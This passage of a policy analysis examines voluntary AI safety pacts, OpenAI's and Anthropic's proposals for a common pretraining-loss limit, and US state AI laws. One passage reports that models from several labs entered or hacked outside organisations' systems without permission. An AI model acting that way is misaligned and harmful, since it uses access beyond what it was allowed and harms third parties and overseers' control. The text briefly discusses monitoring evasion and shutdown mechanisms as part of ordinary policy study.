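The companies also agreed to meet regularly to set standards. The text says it may later make sense to turn the four layers into law, but the signatories committed to them regardless. Mascellino notes the Accord creates no new regulatory requirements. Trump called it morally binding and said AI companies should police themselves.

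All six signatories probably gained from the Accord. They could tell the public that they were acting on safety, and they may have reduced the pressure for stricter rules. The burden was modest, especially for companies that already had internal controls and outside testers. Nvidia, which sells chips to the other signatories, would have lost sales under a limit on speed, but an agreement on audits did not threaten its business.

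The Accord has no penalties. Gan points out that it also does not require companies to publish their audit results, so customers may never learn that a signatory has violated the agreement. A company that falsely claimed in public to comply could in principle face a claim for deceiving consumers, but someone would first have to discover the violation.

Gan's main criticism is that the Accord sets no limit on speed, so each lab has as much to gain from speeding up as before. A voluntary pledge on speed would not help, because each lab would gain by breaking it. Turning the four layers into law would make them binding but still let each lab choose its own speed.

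The audits could reduce the danger by making companies do more safety work. If the audits led every lab to double the share of its computing power used for safety, from 5% to 10%, the chance of catastrophe in Gan's most dangerous scenario would fall from 75% to 67.5%. The labs would use part of the added safety to go faster, raising the share of computing power they put into capability research from 50% to 59%. Gan does not model monitoring or board oversight directly, so these figures don't measure how well either would work.

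Basu reported that Sacks, who advises Trump on AI, welcomed the Accord as companies "accepting responsibility" for safety. Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, said safety is how companies earn trust. Amodei called the Accord only "a start".

A stronger defence of the Accord is that it may prevent failures that companies have a selfish reason to avoid but have managed badly. Anthropic had already reported four cases of its models entering other organisations' systems without permission, and Meta and OpenAI had disclosed similar incidents. On the day of the signing, The New York Times reported that OpenAI executives had dismissed internal safety warnings months before the company's models began hacking outside systems. A board committee that hears directly from an auditor could catch warnings that executives ignore. The Accord does much less about risks that a company knowingly takes to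 get ahead of its competitors.

The Accord may also have attracted six signatures because it required so little. Barrett found the same pattern in environmental treaties, where large groups cooperate fully only when there is little to gain. Musk's company had stayed out of earlier calls for a slowdown, and it might have refused a stricter text. If outside audits become normal, though, auditors would already be in place to check compliance with a later agreement on the speed of development.

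### What the companies have done since

The companies have kept developing and releasing more capable models. OpenAI announced a large set of new products on the day it signed the Accord. Anthropic released Claude Fable 5.2 on 9 November, and it scored 174 on an index that combines many capability tests, according to *The Epoch Brief* (2026) from the research group Epoch AI. The previous record was 169, and the best score had been rising by about 14 points a year, so the gain equalled about four months of progress at that rate. OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra roughly matched the new score later that month.

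Progress inside the companies has gone further. 机器之心's *Anthropic罕见公开损失曲线，曝光3代超强内部模型* (2026) reports that charts Anthropic published in December include three unreleased models, from August, September and November. The November model is much more capable overall than Fable 5.2.

Public support for pacing had not produced a visible slowdown by early December, though this does not show how fast the companies would have moved without the September statements. None of this breaks the Accord, which permits any speed, or contradicts Amodei's essay, which rejects a halt to training. Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* is consistent with the lack of a visible slowdown. It reports how much of the company's research AI performs, how well people oversee its AI agents, and how it divides its computing power. Anthropic said it would expect these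 figures to change if developers coordinated. An inspector would need the figures on computing power to enforce a rule like Gan's, which limits the share spent on capability research.

OpenAI made one potentially expensive choice when Altman postponed the company's share offering until it could "make confident safety decisions". The delay may cost less than it appears to, since OpenAI was reportedly seeking at least $30 billion from private investors at the same time.

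Outside evaluation has advanced, but it still has limits. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) estimated that Anthropic's models were improving on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as between March 2024 and October 2025. Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative, to remove information that could help other developers go faster. METR could still publish its main conclusions about risk and describe which evidence was missing.

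METR's verdict might be enough for a pacing agreement even if rivals could not see the evidence, but they would have to trust METR's judgment, and METR reported significant uncertainty about how to interpret what it saw. On 10 November, the day after releasing Fable 5.2, Anthropic said in an amended filing for its share offering that it had met the threshold for AI-accelerated progress in its safety policy. It based this on what it expected from future models.

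Anthropic and OpenAI also signed a broader statement in Paris on 9 November, together with Microsoft, Mistral AI, five other companies and nine governments. The *Paris Declaration on AI safety and security* (Government.nl, 2026) commits developers to disclose their models' capabilities and known risks, and to build mechanisms that can shut a model down, including during training and internal use. The signatories also agree to publish the non-sensitive results of their evaluations in a common format, which would let customers compare developers. These terms go further than the Accord's in some respects, but they too include no penalties and no limit on the speed of development. Google, Meta, xAI, Nvidia and the US and Chinese governments did not sign.

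### A first proposal for a common limit

On 22 November OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, proposed something closer to a common rule. *Perplexity and Intelligence* (Pachocki, 2026) includes the company's figures for pretraining loss. In pretraining, a model learns to predict the next token, a word or piece of a word, in a very large body of text. Loss measures how badly it predicts, so a lower loss means a better model. The figures show competitors where OpenAI stands, but Pachocki thought shared safety measures were urgent enough to justify publishing them.

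Pachocki expects further transformative capabilities when OpenAI's measure reaches about 0.68 to 0.70. If the figures use natural logarithms, as is usual, the model would then be about as uncertain of each token as if it were choosing between two equally likely options. Developers would commit not to cross a common limit, based on loss and other measurements, until they had reached a specific milestone in understanding and monitoring AI.

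Companies may have little time to agree on a limit. *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss* (Cotra and Denain, 2026) found that OpenAI's loss fell by about 0.022 a year from 2022 to early 2026 and by about 0.156 a year after that. At the new rate, loss would reach a limit set 0.1 below the current level in less than eight months, compared with four and a half years at the old rate.

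The measure is also hard to compare between companies. Davidmanheim (2026) points out in *OpenAI proposes "common limits" for training, but* that Anthropic's models divide text into more tokens per word than OpenAI's do. Suppose two models each have a total loss of 100 on the same passage. If one divides it into 100 tokens and the other into 130, their losses per token are 1.00 and 0.77. The second would appear much closer to the limit although it predicts the passage no better.

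Anthropic's chief science officer replied on 4 December in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (Kaplan, 2026). Kaplan published the company's loss curve and welcomed shared measures for pacing, but described three drawbacks of using loss as a limit.

 The exchange resembles reciprocity: OpenAI gave up some secrecy, and Anthropic did the same 12 days later.

oaoage's *Anthropic の研究* (2026) sets out the drawbacks. Loss does not register what a model learns in reinforcement learning, the later stage of training that rewards it for good answers. A developer can shift the number by changing its training data or the format of the test. And a limit on loss could push developers towards more reinforcement learning, which may be more dangerous. Kaplan's figures for four OpenAI models, scored on Anthropic's capability index, illustrate the first problem:

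| Model | Pretraining loss | Capability score |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 0.904 | 127 |
| o1 | 0.904 | 142.5 |
| o3 | 0.902 | 149 |
| GPT-4.5 | 0.876 | 137 |

A limit of 0.88 would have stopped GPT-4.5 and allowed o3, the more capable model. Developers would keep to such a limit and continue the race by other means. Kaplan prefers to combine measures of overall capability, the ability to evade monitoring, and how much AI speeds up AI research. Anthropic plans to share data with OpenAI and others. More measures would make a limit harder to evade but give the companies more to disagree about. As of early December, the companies had agreed on neither a number nor a penalty for exceeding it.

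### State laws as common rules

Unlike the voluntary agreements, laws in three US states bind every large developer they cover. California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, requires developers to publish safety frameworks and report serious safety incidents within 15 days, and it protects whistleblowers. New York's RAISE Act, which takes effect on 1 January 2027, gives developers 72 hours to report incidents. It applies to developers with annual revenue above $500 million and sets fines of up to $1 million for a first violation, according to The Paypers' *New York RAISE Act* (2026). A similar Illinois law also takes effect at the start of 2027. From 2028 it will be the first state law to require annual independent audits, according to *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI* (2026) by the law firm Morrison Foerster.

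The Illinois audits resemble the third layer of the Accord, but a developer can't gain an advantage by quietly dropping its audits while its rivals keep paying for theirs. This makes the cost easier for developers to accept.

Whether the fines are large enough depends on what a developer would gain by breaking the law. A fine of $1 million is 0.2% of the revenue of the smallest company that New York covers. It may be enough to make a company publish a document, but a company has more to gain by hiding an incident. If disclosing an incident would cost a developer $50 million in sales, and hiding it carried a 20% chance of being caught, getting caught would have to cost more than $250 million to deter the developer. Nearly all of that would have to come from customers, investors and courts rather than from the fine.

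California also penalises a developer that fails to follow its own published framework. This turns a voluntary promise into a legal duty, which the Seoul commitments could not do. But it gives developers a reason to promise less. If breaking an unconditional promise carries a fine, a company has more reason to include a clause that lets it relax its safeguards when a rival does.

Developers may also fall outside a law's technical definitions. California's SB 53 defines a frontier model as one trained with more than 10^26 computing operations. In December, Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish said that most Claude models released in 2026, including some that advanced the frontier, had used less computing power than that, 机器之心 reported. The law also counts later rounds of training, so some of these models may still qualify. But as developers learn to do more with less computing power, a fixed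 threshold will miss more of the models it was meant to cover.

None of the three laws limits how fast companies develop AI, and fines of this size could not enforce such a limit. In Gan's model, the penalty that removes a lab's incentive to cheat is about 2.7% of its expected value for each month gained. For a company worth $1.4 trillion, the valuation OpenAI was reportedly seeking in September, that is about $38 billion a month. A regulator would need either fines on that scale or the power to keep a model off the market. The federal government used that power in June without a published rule.
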